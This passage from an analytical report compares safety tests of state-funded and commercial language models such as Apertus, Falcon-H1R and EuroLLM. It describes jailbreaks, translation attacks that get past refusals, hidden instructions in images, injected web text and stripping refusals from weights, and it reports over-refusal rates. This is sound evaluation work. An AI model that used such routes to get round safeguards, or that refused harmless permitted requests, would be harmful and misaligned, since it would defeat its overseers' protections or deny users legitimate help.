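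Falcon was not among the 19 models, and there seems to be no published test of how it answers questions about Emirati politics. The closest study, *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026), instead measured Orientalism, the habit of treating the Middle East as a passive and backward object of Western explanation. It compared a 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 280 conversations about the region. On a scale from 0 to 3, where a higher score means more Orientalist framing, Falcon scored 2.18 and GPT-4 scored 1.73. So building a model in Abu Dhabi did not guarantee a more local point of view. However, GPT-4 is probably far larger, and Anthropic's Claude did the scoring, with no independent human check on the reliability of its scores.

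One conversation from this study shows why the scale cannot detect whether a model favors a government's position. Asked how people in the Middle East and the West take part in political debate, GPT-4 described Middle Eastern debate with words such as "restricted" and "state-controlled", and scored 2.57. Falcon described citizens as active participants within certain constraints and scored a much better 0.43. Shahid reasonably counts Falcon's answer as more respectful of the people concerned, but an official who wanted to play down censorship might also prefer it, and it would still get the better score.

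Safety tests can have the same problem, because governments and their critics disagree about what is harmful. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) describes a test that scored five models' answers on sensitive regional topics from both a government and an opposition viewpoint. More answers about repression, human rights and disputed history counted as harmful from the government viewpoint, while more answers about governance and political dynamics counted as harmful from the opposition viewpoint. A developer that trained a model to be "safe" by the government's standard could therefore teach it to avoid discussing repression without giving it any instructions about politics.

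Researchers could test Falcon directly at little cost, since its weights are public. They could ask it matched questions in Arabic and English about, for example, jailed critics in the UAE, Egypt and France, and compare its answers with those of a commercial model of similar size. Testing the base model too would help show whether any slant came from pretraining or post-training. Until someone does this, there is no good evidence on whether Falcon favours Abu Dhabi's rulers.

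### Commercial models have slants too

In 2025 the American security expert Bruce Schneier praised Apertus as proof that AI can benefit the public "without economic interests and stolen data", according to Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*. He is right that the Swiss universities do not need Apertus to sell advertising or subscriptions, but the commercial models that helped to train it reflect their makers' choices. Among the American models Buyl and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok leaned towards those who stressed national sovereignty and central authority. Private ownership does not make models neutral, and Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is possible at all.

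A later study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), found much less variety. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and set their answers against those of 184 members of parliament. All the models clustered left of the parliamentary centre, and neither a model's country of origin nor whether its release was open or closed predicted its position. However, the questions covered matters such as a Swiss minimum wage, on which the American and Chinese governments have no position to defend. The result therefore does not rule out a slant on subjects that matter more to those governments.

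In a second experiment, Barmettler had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok voted No on 94% of them and a Mistral model on 83%, and both rejected progressive proposals about as often as conservative ones. The study did not test Apertus, but researchers could use the same ballots to find out whether the Charter's preference for careful steps gives Apertus a similar bias against change.

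Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to disclose the choices that shape a model's views, rather than enforce neutrality. By that standard, Apertus compares well with commercial models, since anyone can read the Charter, the instructions to the judge and the survey results. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave, but they keep most of their training data secret. TII and the EuroLLM team have published less about their models' values than either company.

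Disclosure matters more when people cannot choose their model. Someone who dislikes Grok's slant can switch to Gemini, but someone dealing with a public office that uses the national model has to accept that model.

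## What safety tests did the developers run before release?

The Apertus team ran the most varied tests. It used standard benchmarks, then tested the models by hand, and for version 1.5 it also gave outside security specialists early access. TII ran one large automatic test on Falcon-H1R. The evaluation chapter of *EuroLLM-22B* covers only ability and translation. AI Sweden relied on its approved testers to find problems with GPT-SW3. None of the four developers is known to have published a score that would have stopped a release.

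### Five benchmarks, mostly in English

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed method for marking the answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used five for the first Apertus models:

- BBQ asks questions in which a stereotype suggests the wrong answer.
- HarmBench asks for help with eight kinds of harm, from chemical weapons to harassment. Some requests are plain and others are wrapped in jailbreaks.
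- RealToxicityPrompts gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it continues abusively. The team used a tenth of the prompts.
- ToxiGen checks whether the model recognises text that insults a group without using openly abusive words.
- LinguaSafe covers crime, explicit content, fairness, harm and privacy in 12 languages.

The first four benchmarks are in English, and LinguaSafe's 12 languages, which include Arabic, Bengali, Serbian and Vietnamese, include none of Switzerland's national languages. These benchmarks therefore did not test how Apertus would behave in German or French, or in most of the 149 languages in its post-training data. The team acknowledged this gap and noted that safety training in English carries over poorly to other languages, so translating a harmful request may be enough to make it succeed.

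ToxiGen and at least part of LinguaSafe measure whether a model can tell harmful text from harmless text. A model can pass such a test and still help with a harmful request.

Automatic marking can also be wrong, especially outside English. In one case, a user asked Apertus to translate a short Portuguese exchange in which one person threatens another. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese, but it gave the English translation a violence score about 0.9 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer relying on this tool would have penalized Apertus for an accurate translation and missed the threat in the original.

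The team also based a test on the Charter's article on preventing harm. They used a language model to turn the article into nine classes of risk, such as enabling discrimination or failing to respond properly to signs of self-harm, and to write prompts for them. This ties the test to the team's own rules, but the same people wrote those rules and chose how to test them.

### Testing by hand with the refusals switched off

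Apertus performed much like other open models on the standard benchmarks, so the team also tested it on cases known to cause trouble for language models. The team chose five areas: weapons that kill indiscriminately, military knowledge, medical misinformation, claims about private people, and disinformation in small languages. For each area, it wrote down the risk and the ability it wanted the model to keep. For example, Apertus should still answer general chemistry questions and help a novelist write about a chemical attack.

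The team ran the weapons and military tests on versions of the models that no longer refused. When an ordinary model refuses to give dangerous instructions, testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could have given them. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so the release is safe only if the model would give little useful help with dangerous tasks without them.

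Xu and colleagues extended this approach to nine areas for Apertus 1.5. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is less widely used, has a different alphabet and has many speakers in Switzerland. Testers also held long conversations with the unmodified models, playing a malicious user who pretended to have an innocent purpose.

| Area | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
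|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | No more useful than other quick sources | Nothing beyond what is on the web; refused less often in Serbian |
| Military knowledge | No tactics detailed enough to be useful | Nothing useful |
| Disinformation in small languages | Common detectors recognised the text as machine-written | Same result |
| Harmful health advice | Mostly resisted false claims, less well in smaller languages | Warned users consistently, except in Serbian |
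| Claims about private people | Refused consistently, less so for names close to those of public figures | Mostly refused; accepted an invented lawsuit more readily in Serbian |
| Sexual abuse, including of children | Not among the five areas | Refused more than 1.0; similar to open models of its size |
| Cyberattacks | Not among the five areas | Less useful than other common open models |
| Hidden instructions in images | Not applicable (text only) | Did not follow them |
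| Propaganda and disputed territories | Not among the five areas | Little repetition of false stories, little bias |

The Apertus team concluded that none of these results justified delaying either release. That conclusion is believable for weapons, because the team looked at what the models could do without their refusals. But neither account gives the number of test cases in each area, so a reader cannot judge how thorough the testing was. The tests also cover the models only as released. An attacker could train a model further on relevant papers, or paste such papers into the prompt, which got around the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

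The team left biological and nuclear weapons out of the manual tests for version 1.5, arguing that an attacker working at home would lack the equipment or materials and that such tests matter more for frontier models. The argument is reasonable for a model of modest ability, but it assumes a lone amateur, and a better-equipped group might gain more from written advice.

The team ran WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The 8B model answered 53.4% correctly and the 70B model 56.9%, where guessing would give about 25%. The questions are far from a working recipe, so these scores do not contradict the manual tests. However, the team included WMDP in the average of 37 benchmarks that it used to follow progress during post-training, and the published averages can be reproduced only if a higher WMDP score counts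 as an improvement. This changes the average by less than half a point, but it means that a model with more hazardous knowledge would have had a slightly higher average.

The disinformation test used a weak standard. Few people run a detector on a social media post before believing it, so a text can mislead readers even if free software would identify it as machine-written. For version 1.0, the team also noted that native speakers could spot mistakes in the smallest languages it tried, but that protection shrinks as the model improves. For example, bilingual readers' score for the 8B model's translations into Sursilvan rose from 52 to 77 out of 100 between the two versions.

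### Outside specialists

Three organisations examined Apertus 1.5 before release, in addition to the 15 that checked whether it was ready for use. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, received the models for the weapons tests. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence ministry's technology office, looked at overall risk. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a commercial security firm, tested whether the models could help someone attack computer systems.

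Orange found that Apertus was of limited use for attacks, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. It also found that Apertus could not keep to a required output format reliably enough for an attacker to automate an operation. The Apertus safety team decided that these findings were no reason to block the release. The formatting weakness is not much of a safeguard, though, because ordinary developers want better formatting and can probably train the model to produce it. Apertus's general lack of hacking skill is a stronger reason for confidence.

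Xu and colleagues report Orange's finding from the manual tests but no separate findings from Spiez Laboratory or the Cyber-Defence Campus. Publishing the latter two organisations' assessments would help, because their staff know the subject better than a university team does. Both belong to the federal government, which also funds the universities behind Apertus, so they are independent of the developers but not of the state.

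### Images, speech, reasoning and tools

Version 1.5 accepts images and audio, can reason at length before answering, and is better at calling outside tools. Each ability gives users, or others whose content reaches the model, a new way to cause trouble, and the team tested some of these abilities more thoroughly than others.

The testers focused most on images. A picture can contain text that tells the model to ignore its user, including white text on a white background, which a person would not see. In manual tests, Apertus did not follow such instructions. The team also ran MM-Safety, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with images. The 8B model responded safely 62.0% of the time, or 65.8% with reasoning switched on, and the 70B model 71.5%. These results are much worse than the manual tests would suggest.

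The speech results in Xu and colleagues' main comparison cover transcription, translation and understanding. The descriptions of the manual tests include no case in which a user speaks a harmful request. Apertus converts sound into tokens that enter the same model as text, so refusals learned from written examples may carry over to speech, but only a test could confirm this.

The team tried reasoning mode on MM-Safety, but it switched reasoning off for the safety benchmarks it tracked during post-training. The results of those benchmarks may not apply to Public AI's chat service, which offers the 70B reasoning model.

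When a model uses tools, the main danger is that it reads a web page or document containing hostile instructions and follows them. The manual tests covered hidden instructions only in images. The team also ran RealGuardrails, three tests of whether a model keeps to the host's rules, including when a user tries to override them. In those tests, the hostile text comes from the user, not from a page that an honest user has asked the model to read. This gap will matter more because CSCS (2026) announced a service in July 2026 that lets its users build agents, programs in which a model takes actions on its own. For now, Swiss AI recommends against using tools in reasoning mode because the model does not support the combination.

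### What would have stopped Apertus

The decision to release Apertus 1.5 drew on a recommendation that its safety and security lead made from the full manual test report. Under the team's rule for blocking a model, people judge which risks count as likely and severe.

The team often compared Apertus with other open models. Version 1.5 passed on health advice and claims about private people, despite its failures in Serbian, because it did better than other commonly used open-weight models. It passed on cyberattacks because it was less useful for carrying them out than those models were, and its results on sexual abuse were similar to theirs.

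This comparison makes sense for attackers, who can choose the most helpful model, but much less sense for people who trust a chatbot's advice. A Serbian speaker who asks a public service about a dangerous home remedy is not choosing between models, and bad advice from Apertus would do just as much harm even if another model's advice were worse. An absolute standard, such as a maximum share of wrong answers on a list of dangerous health claims, would suit this risk better.

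Xu and colleagues also listed what they had not tested. They compared their work with two published lists of AI risks, from the US standards institute NIST and the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and marked each risk in a table as fully, partly or not evaluated. For example, they did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. A bank or an election office can use the table to see which tests it still needs to run.

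When Swiss AI released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, the model card listed the safety benchmarks without scores and promised a technical report in the coming weeks. The report, which included the account of the manual tests, came out in October. Organisations that adopted the models at launch could not check the test results unless they had been given early access.

### Why the Apertus team left jailbreaks to the hosts

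Hernández-Cano and colleagues put jailbreak resistance out of scope for the first release. They reasoned that training a model to withstand hostile prompts does little good when anyone with the weights can undo it. They also argued that a model cannot suppress every potentially harmful behaviour without becoming useless for some legitimate work. Doctors, security researchers and novelists, for example, all ask questions that resemble dangerous ones. The team therefore left protection against jailbreaks to the guardrails of whoever hosts the model.

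This is a good argument about attackers who run the model themselves. But many people use Apertus through a website or app, where they can type prompts but cannot change the weights. The model's own resistance still matters there, especially if the host adds no guardrail.

The argument for leaving safety filtering to hosts is weakest for small languages, where Apertus has the most to offer. Leaving it to hosts is workable only if they can buy or build a filter that handles the language. A host that wants one for Romansh or Serbian would probably have to use a filter built mainly for English, and the Portuguese example shows how such filters can fail.

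The released models, however, also refuse many reasonable requests. Xu and colleagues tracked refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The 8B Apertus 1.5 refused 3.6% of them after fine-tuning on examples and 81.5% by the end of post-training. The 70B model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. Most of the increase came from preference training that was not aimed at jailbreak resistance.

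Frequent refusals are also weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and robustness under attack as separate properties, because a model can reliably refuse plain requests and still comply when someone disguises them. HarmBench included some jailbreaks from the start, so the Apertus team had measured this weakness even though it had not set out to fix it. For version 1.5, the team added RealGuardrails and a set of hostile prompts in eight languages. A sensible compromise would be to publish the jailbreak results for each major language, so that hosts know how much protection to add.

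### What Falcon's 98% leaves out

TII tested Falcon-H1R on 81,970 prompts from five groups of safety benchmarks. Chaabane and colleagues used a single automatic classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to judge the results. It rated 98.19% of the final answers safe and flagged the other 1,480 or so. It also judged the reasoning traces, in which the model works through a problem before answering, and rated 92.60% of them safe.

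The overall figure depends heavily on its mix of prompts, 88% of which came from two collections, ALERT and SALAD-Bench. On the 50 prompts that JailbreakBench labels as jailbreaks, the classifier rated only 90% of the answers safe. With so few prompts, the true rate could be between about 78% and 97%. If each jailbreak had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tried ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

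The classifier makes mistakes too. If it catches a share a of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share b of the safe ones, then the true share of unsafe answers is

p = (f − b) / (a − b),

where f is the share it flagged, here 0.0181. If it caught 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, about 1.0% of the answers were really unsafe. If it caught only half and never raised a false alarm, the figure would be 3.6%. These error rates are only illustrations. TII describes no check of the classifier against human judgment, so the true figure is unknown.

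Chaabane and colleagues attribute the reasoning traces' lower score to the model having to consider why a request is harmful before it can refuse, while the classifier reacts to the subject matter. They write that the gap does not indicate a safety failure, and suggest that organisations may prefer to hide the traces from users.

In the developers' own tests, the classifier rated 98.18% of texts safe when it was given each trace together with its final answer, although each text contained the same trace. Most of the warnings about traces may have been false alarms that the ending cleared up, or a polite refusal at the end may have caused the classifier to miss dangerous details earlier on. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged traces to find out which. On one set of 550 harmful questions, the classifier flagged about 98 traces but only 11 answers, and one person could read that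 many traces in a day or two. Hiding the traces would also protect only people who use a hosted version, because anyone who runs the downloaded model can see its reasoning.

The score does not measure how often Falcon-H1R refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. The test also covers only the model as released. TII's safety appendix describes no test with the refusals removed, and no specialist assessment of whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The cyberattack assessment was the most needed, because Falcon-H1R is a small model trained mainly on mathematics, code and science.

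The appendix does not specify a score that would have prevented release, so readers cannot tell whether 95% or 90% would have led to a different decision. The developers interpreted the results as evidence of robust safety after the fact.

### EuroLLM and GPT-SW3

The EuroLLM team evaluated its 22B model on following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and translation. It used three language models as judges and found that they agreed with human judgements more than rule-based marking did. The benchmarks in the main text of *EuroLLM-22B* do not measure harmful answers, bias or resistance to hostile prompts, though the team may have run safety checks that it did not report there.

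Some of the missing evidence comes from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who ran a preview version of EuroLLM-22B and the finished 9B model through four of the benchmarks they used for Apertus. But they were building a rival model, and the EuroLLM team later replaced the 22B model's instruction data and trained it again. The preview's results may therefore not apply to the final version.

AI Sweden's restricted release of GPT-SW3 lasted about 11 months and was closer to a trial than a benchmark. A trial can reveal problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss, particularly in Swedish, which had few safety tests at the time. But cooperative partners with real projects are unlikely to behave like attackers, and AI Sweden did not describe the partners' findings when it widened access.

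### Evaluations by other organisations

In 2026 an EPFL laboratory worked with the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN agencies, on evaluating the safety of language models. EPFL describes the result as a practical framework that others can adapt to assess AI systems. The description does not mention Apertus, the Swiss model, so the project does not count as an independent safety test of it. The framework could still help public bodies that have to choose a model but lack their own specialists.

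AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside assessment of the public summary of Apertus's training data, gave the summary grades of C and C+. A poor summary makes it harder to check what the model was trained on, but the grades don't measure whether Apertus answers dangerous questions.

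## How do the models score beside commercial open-weight models?

State-funded models score about as well as commercial open-weight models on HarmBench, a common test of whether a model helps with harmful requests. Scores vary far more between individual developers than between the two groups. The commercial models score clearly better on tests of bias. Jailbreaks succeed against Apertus about as often as against Meta's Llama and much more often than against Alibaba's Qwen. The Apertus team, which ran the main comparisons, did not include Falcon or GPT-SW3, so two of the four national models have no comparable scores.

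### One set of tests for 20 models

In 2025 Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran 20 models through the same safety tests. The full HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). A classifier decides whether the model did what the request asked, and the score is the attack success rate. The overall score gives jailbreaks five times the weight of plain requests. The 70B Apertus scored 10.3 on plain requests and 36.2 on jailbreaks, so its overall score is (10.3 + 5 × 36.2) / 6 = 31.9.

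The BBQ score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly despite the stereotype. The ToxiGen score is the share of texts that a model correctly labels as hateful or harmless. The two kinds are equally common, so guessing scores about 50%. The RealToxicityPrompts score is the share of a model's continuations that Llama Guard 3 classified as toxic.

The table covers eight models with clear government funding, seven commercial models, and two from the nonprofit Allen Institute. Scores are percentages. Lower is better on HarmBench and RealToxicityPrompts, and higher is better on BBQ and ToxiGen.

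| Model | Origin | HarmBench, overall | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 0.2 |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 80.2 | 0.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | EU | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 | 0.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | EU | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
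| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 57.7 | 84.3 | 1.6 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 1.3 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 4.2 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 42.2 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 38.1 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 73.6 | 84.7 | 0.4 |
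| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 78.4 | 85.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 16.2 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Allen Institute | 10.7 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 63.8 | 85.1 | 0.4 |

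### The gap between the groups

The average HarmBench score of the eight state-funded models is

(31.9 + 35.2 + 8.0 + 6.0 + 7.0 + 33.9 + 14.5 + 45.3) / 8 = 22.7,

and that of the seven commercial models is

(42.2 + 49.4 + 38.1 + 38.8 + 10.6 + 12.0 + 16.2) / 7 = 29.6.

The state-funded models therefore complied with harmful requests 6.9 percentage points less often on average. But scores range from 6.0 to 45.3 among the state-funded models and from 10.6 to 49.4 among the commercial ones, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 8 points, which is more than the difference itself. The state-funded model has the lower attack rate in 39 of the 56 possible pairings of a state-funded model with a commercial one, where chance alone would give about 28. These figures slightly favour the state-funded models, but even they overstate the evidence, because models from the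 same developer are not independent.

The commercial average also depends on which companies the team chose. It would be 42.1 without the three Qwen models, while those three alone average 12.9, well below the state-funded average. A model's developer is a better guide to its score than whether it is commercial or state-funded. Llama's two scores are 0.7 points apart, EuroLLM's 2.0, Apertus's 3.3, Qwen's at most 5.6 and Gemma's 7.2. OLMo is the exception, with a gap of 11.8 points between its two sizes.

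Apertus does better on plain harmful requests than its overall score suggests. The 70B model complied with 10.3% of them, the same rate as Qwen3 8B, the best of the commercial models. Its overall score is poor because five-sixths of it comes from jailbreaks, and the team had decided to leave defending against them to whoever hosts the model.

Every commercial model outscored every state-funded model on BBQ. The best state-funded model, the 70B Apertus, scored 67.4, and the worst commercial one, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 70.8. On ToxiGen, ALLaM was the only state-funded model that beat any commercial one, by 0.3 points. EuroLLM 9B and Minerva did little better than guessing.

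Both tests are multiple-choice, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives each answer. A model that reads and reasons better will usually score higher, regardless of what its developer did about bias, so the commercial lead probably reflects general ability. A public office screening job applications with one of the national models would still get more stereotyped answers. The RealToxicityPrompts scores are too low to separate the groups, although Salamandra's 4.2% stands out.

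### Why does EuroLLM score so well?

EuroLLM's models complied with fewer of the HarmBench requests (6.0% and 8.0%) than Apertus did (31.9% and 35.2%), even though the Apertus team published far more safety work. The EuroLLM team reported no safety tests for its 22B model.

Size does not explain the difference. EuroLLM 9B and Apertus 8B are nearly the same size, but their scores are 29 points apart. The larger EuroLLM, Gemma, Llama and OLMo models in the table did worse than the smaller ones, while the larger Apertus and Qwen models did better. The smallest model that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested, Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, had the highest attack success rate of all 20, at 51.1%.

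Another possibility is that EuroLLM tries to help but produces nothing usable, so the classifier doesn't count a success. Weakness alone cannot explain the result, because Minerva scored much lower than EuroLLM on BBQ and still complied with a third of the harmful requests. But jailbreaks are often long and convoluted, and a model that follows complicated instructions badly might misunderstand them. EuroLLM 9B does have trouble with complicated instructions. It scored 0.5% or less on all three versions of Xu and colleagues' test of whether models could call several outside tools at once.

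The third explanation is that EuroLLM learned to refuse from the commercial models that wrote many of its example answers. A similar case makes this plausible. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model related to Llama 3.1, had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), it passed 95% of HarmBench, while Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B passed 62.75%. Meta's result implies an attack success rate of about 37%, close to the 38.1% the Apertus team measured, so the two set-ups seem comparable. Ordinary instruction data can evidently produce a low attack success rate. Apertus also learned from answers written by Llama and Qwen, but did not become hard to jailbreak.

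Researchers could test these explanations cheaply:

- Reading a few hundred of EuroLLM's answers would show whether it refused or tried and failed.
- Removing the model's refusals and repeating the test would separate the same two cases. If the attack rate stayed low, the model would be too weak to help, and if it jumped, the refusals had been doing the work.
- The instruction data is public, so researchers could count the refusals in it, train the base model again without them, and see whether the low score disappeared.

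The most likely explanation for EuroLLM's apparent safety seems to be that it inherited refusals from the models its team used to write training examples. If so, that safety is partly accidental and could change with new instruction data, which the final 22B model already has.

EuroLLM's low rate does not extend to images either. Xu and colleagues also ran the image benchmark MM-Safety on other developers' models. Gemma 4 12B gave unsafe responses to 18.0% of requests, Qwen3-VL 8B to 22.0%, the Allen Institute's Molmo2 8B to 25.1%, Apertus 1.5 70B to 28.5%, and Apertus 1.5 8B to 38.0%. EuroVLM 9B, the image-reading model in the EuroLLM family, gave unsafe responses to 52.1%. Xu and colleagues describe the Apertus results as normal for open models of similar size, which is generous, since only EuroVLM did worse than the 8B Apertus.

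### The 2026 versions

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Apertus 1.5, replacing several of the older models with newer ones. They also added PolygloToxicityPrompts, which tests in seven languages whether a model continues a text abusively.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
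| HarmBench (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| BBQ (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 87.3 |

The 8B Apertus now complies with 1.3% of plain harmful requests, down from 16.2%. But jailbreaks still succeed 31.5% of the time, down from 39.0%, and they largely determine the overall score. Alibaba's models improved much faster over the same period, from an attack success rate of 16.2% for its 8B model of 2025 to 1.6% for its 9B model of 2026.

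Apertus became more toxic. The share of abusive continuations on PolygloToxicityPrompts rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the 8B model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the 70B model. Xu and colleagues note that toxicity is low throughout but do not discuss the rise.

The gains on ToxiGen may be smaller than they look. Xu and colleagues report a rise of 11.4 points for the 8B model and 24.3 for the 70B model, compared with new runs of Apertus 1.0. The old models scored 70.4 and 62.5 in those runs, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues had reported 80.2 and 70.3. Measured from the original scores, the gains are 1.6 and 16.5 points. Llama's score was nearly the same in both reports (87.4 and 87.3), so the test itself seems stable, and neither report explains why the Apertus scores changed. Xu and colleagues also used BBQ and ToxiGen to guide decisions during post-training and held out HarmBench as an independent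 check, so the modest HarmBench gain is the more trustworthy measure of progress.

Qwen3.5 9B also answered fewer questions correctly than the 8B Apertus 1.5 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge (45.8% against about 53%), although it is the stronger model in general. Alibaba may have kept such material out of its training data. The scoring method may instead suit Qwen3.5 badly. The team scored both WMDP and ToxiGen by comparing answer probabilities, and Qwen3.5 also did worse on ToxiGen than its predecessor.

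### Safety in other languages

These tests are nearly all in English, but the national models exist largely to serve other languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also scored the first Apertus models on LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark that gives severe cases more weight and on which lower scores are better. The 70B model scored between 38.1 and 57.8, depending on the language and the kind of harm, and the 8B model between 40.9 and 64.0. The benchmark's developers had reported average scores of 21 to 45 for open-weight models.

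The two ranges are not directly comparable, because one consists of separate scores for each kind of harm and the other of averages. Averaged across the five kinds of harm, the 70B Apertus's scores range from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, just above the worst score in the open-weight range. English was its second-worst language, at 48.8. The model did worst on fairness, at about 55 on average, and best on crime, at about 40.

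This even result across languages seems to contradict the team's manual tests, in which Apertus was less careful in Serbian. One reason may be that LinguaSafe includes questions where the model has to pick out unsafe prompts from a list. A model can recognise a dangerous request equally well in Serbian and English and still be more likely to answer it in Serbian. The models did not always answer these questions in the required format, so the team wrote extra instructions that reduced formatting errors to 0.20% for the 70B model and 0.01% for the 8B model. Other groups that ran the benchmark without such instructions may have counted badly formatted answers as unsafe.

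*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured compliance directly in up to 60 languages. Schlag is one of the leads of Apertus, so the team was partly testing its own work. Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers first had a model take 200 HarmBench requests, replace the dangerous words with placeholders, such as one for an illegal substance, and translate only the harmless frame. They then filled the placeholders with harmful terms, with local references such as an extremist group from the country concerned, or with harmless terms. The harmless versions show whether a model refuses a request merely because it sounds like a dangerous one.

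The table's first four columns give the share of harmful requests each model complied with, and the last two give the share of harmless requests it refused. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | English | Translated | Local references | In jailbreaks | Harmless, refused | Harmless in jailbreaks, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 31.8 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
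| Apertus 1.0 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 30.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (Allen Institute) | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 16.8 |

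English safety scores are a poor guide to how models behave in other languages. OLMo 3.1 refused every harmful request in English but complied with 13.7% of them in translation, while Llama was least safe in English. Both original Apertus models did worse in translation. Version 1.5 fixed most of that, but it refused a quarter of the harmless requests. The three Apertus models also had the highest jailbreak success rates. Every commercial model in the table resisted jailbreaks better, but those models refused between 13% and 56% of harmless requests written in the same jailbreak format, compared with at most 8.7% for Apertus. A company with millions of anonymous users might gladly accept that tradeoff, but a translation service for public officials probably would not.

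Fifteen safety experts also checked samples in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals in the last two columns were probably justified.

To improve safety across languages, Neuwinger and colleagues trained the 8B Apertus 1.5 further on examples in 44 languages and then on preferences between its own answers. The attack success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 2.3% to 1.3%, and the refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 23.2% to 6.0%. But the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU dropped from 70.2% to 64.0%, and its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K dropped from 80.2% to 72.4%. The same training also reduced attack success for Llama and OLMo models, so any developer could use it, whether publicly or privately funded.

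The most relevant evidence for EuroLLM comes from other models. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*) wrote harmful requests in 12 EU languages, all of which EuroLLM covers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.6% of the requests in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70B version varied much less, complying with 3.3%, 7.4% and 5.6% respectively.

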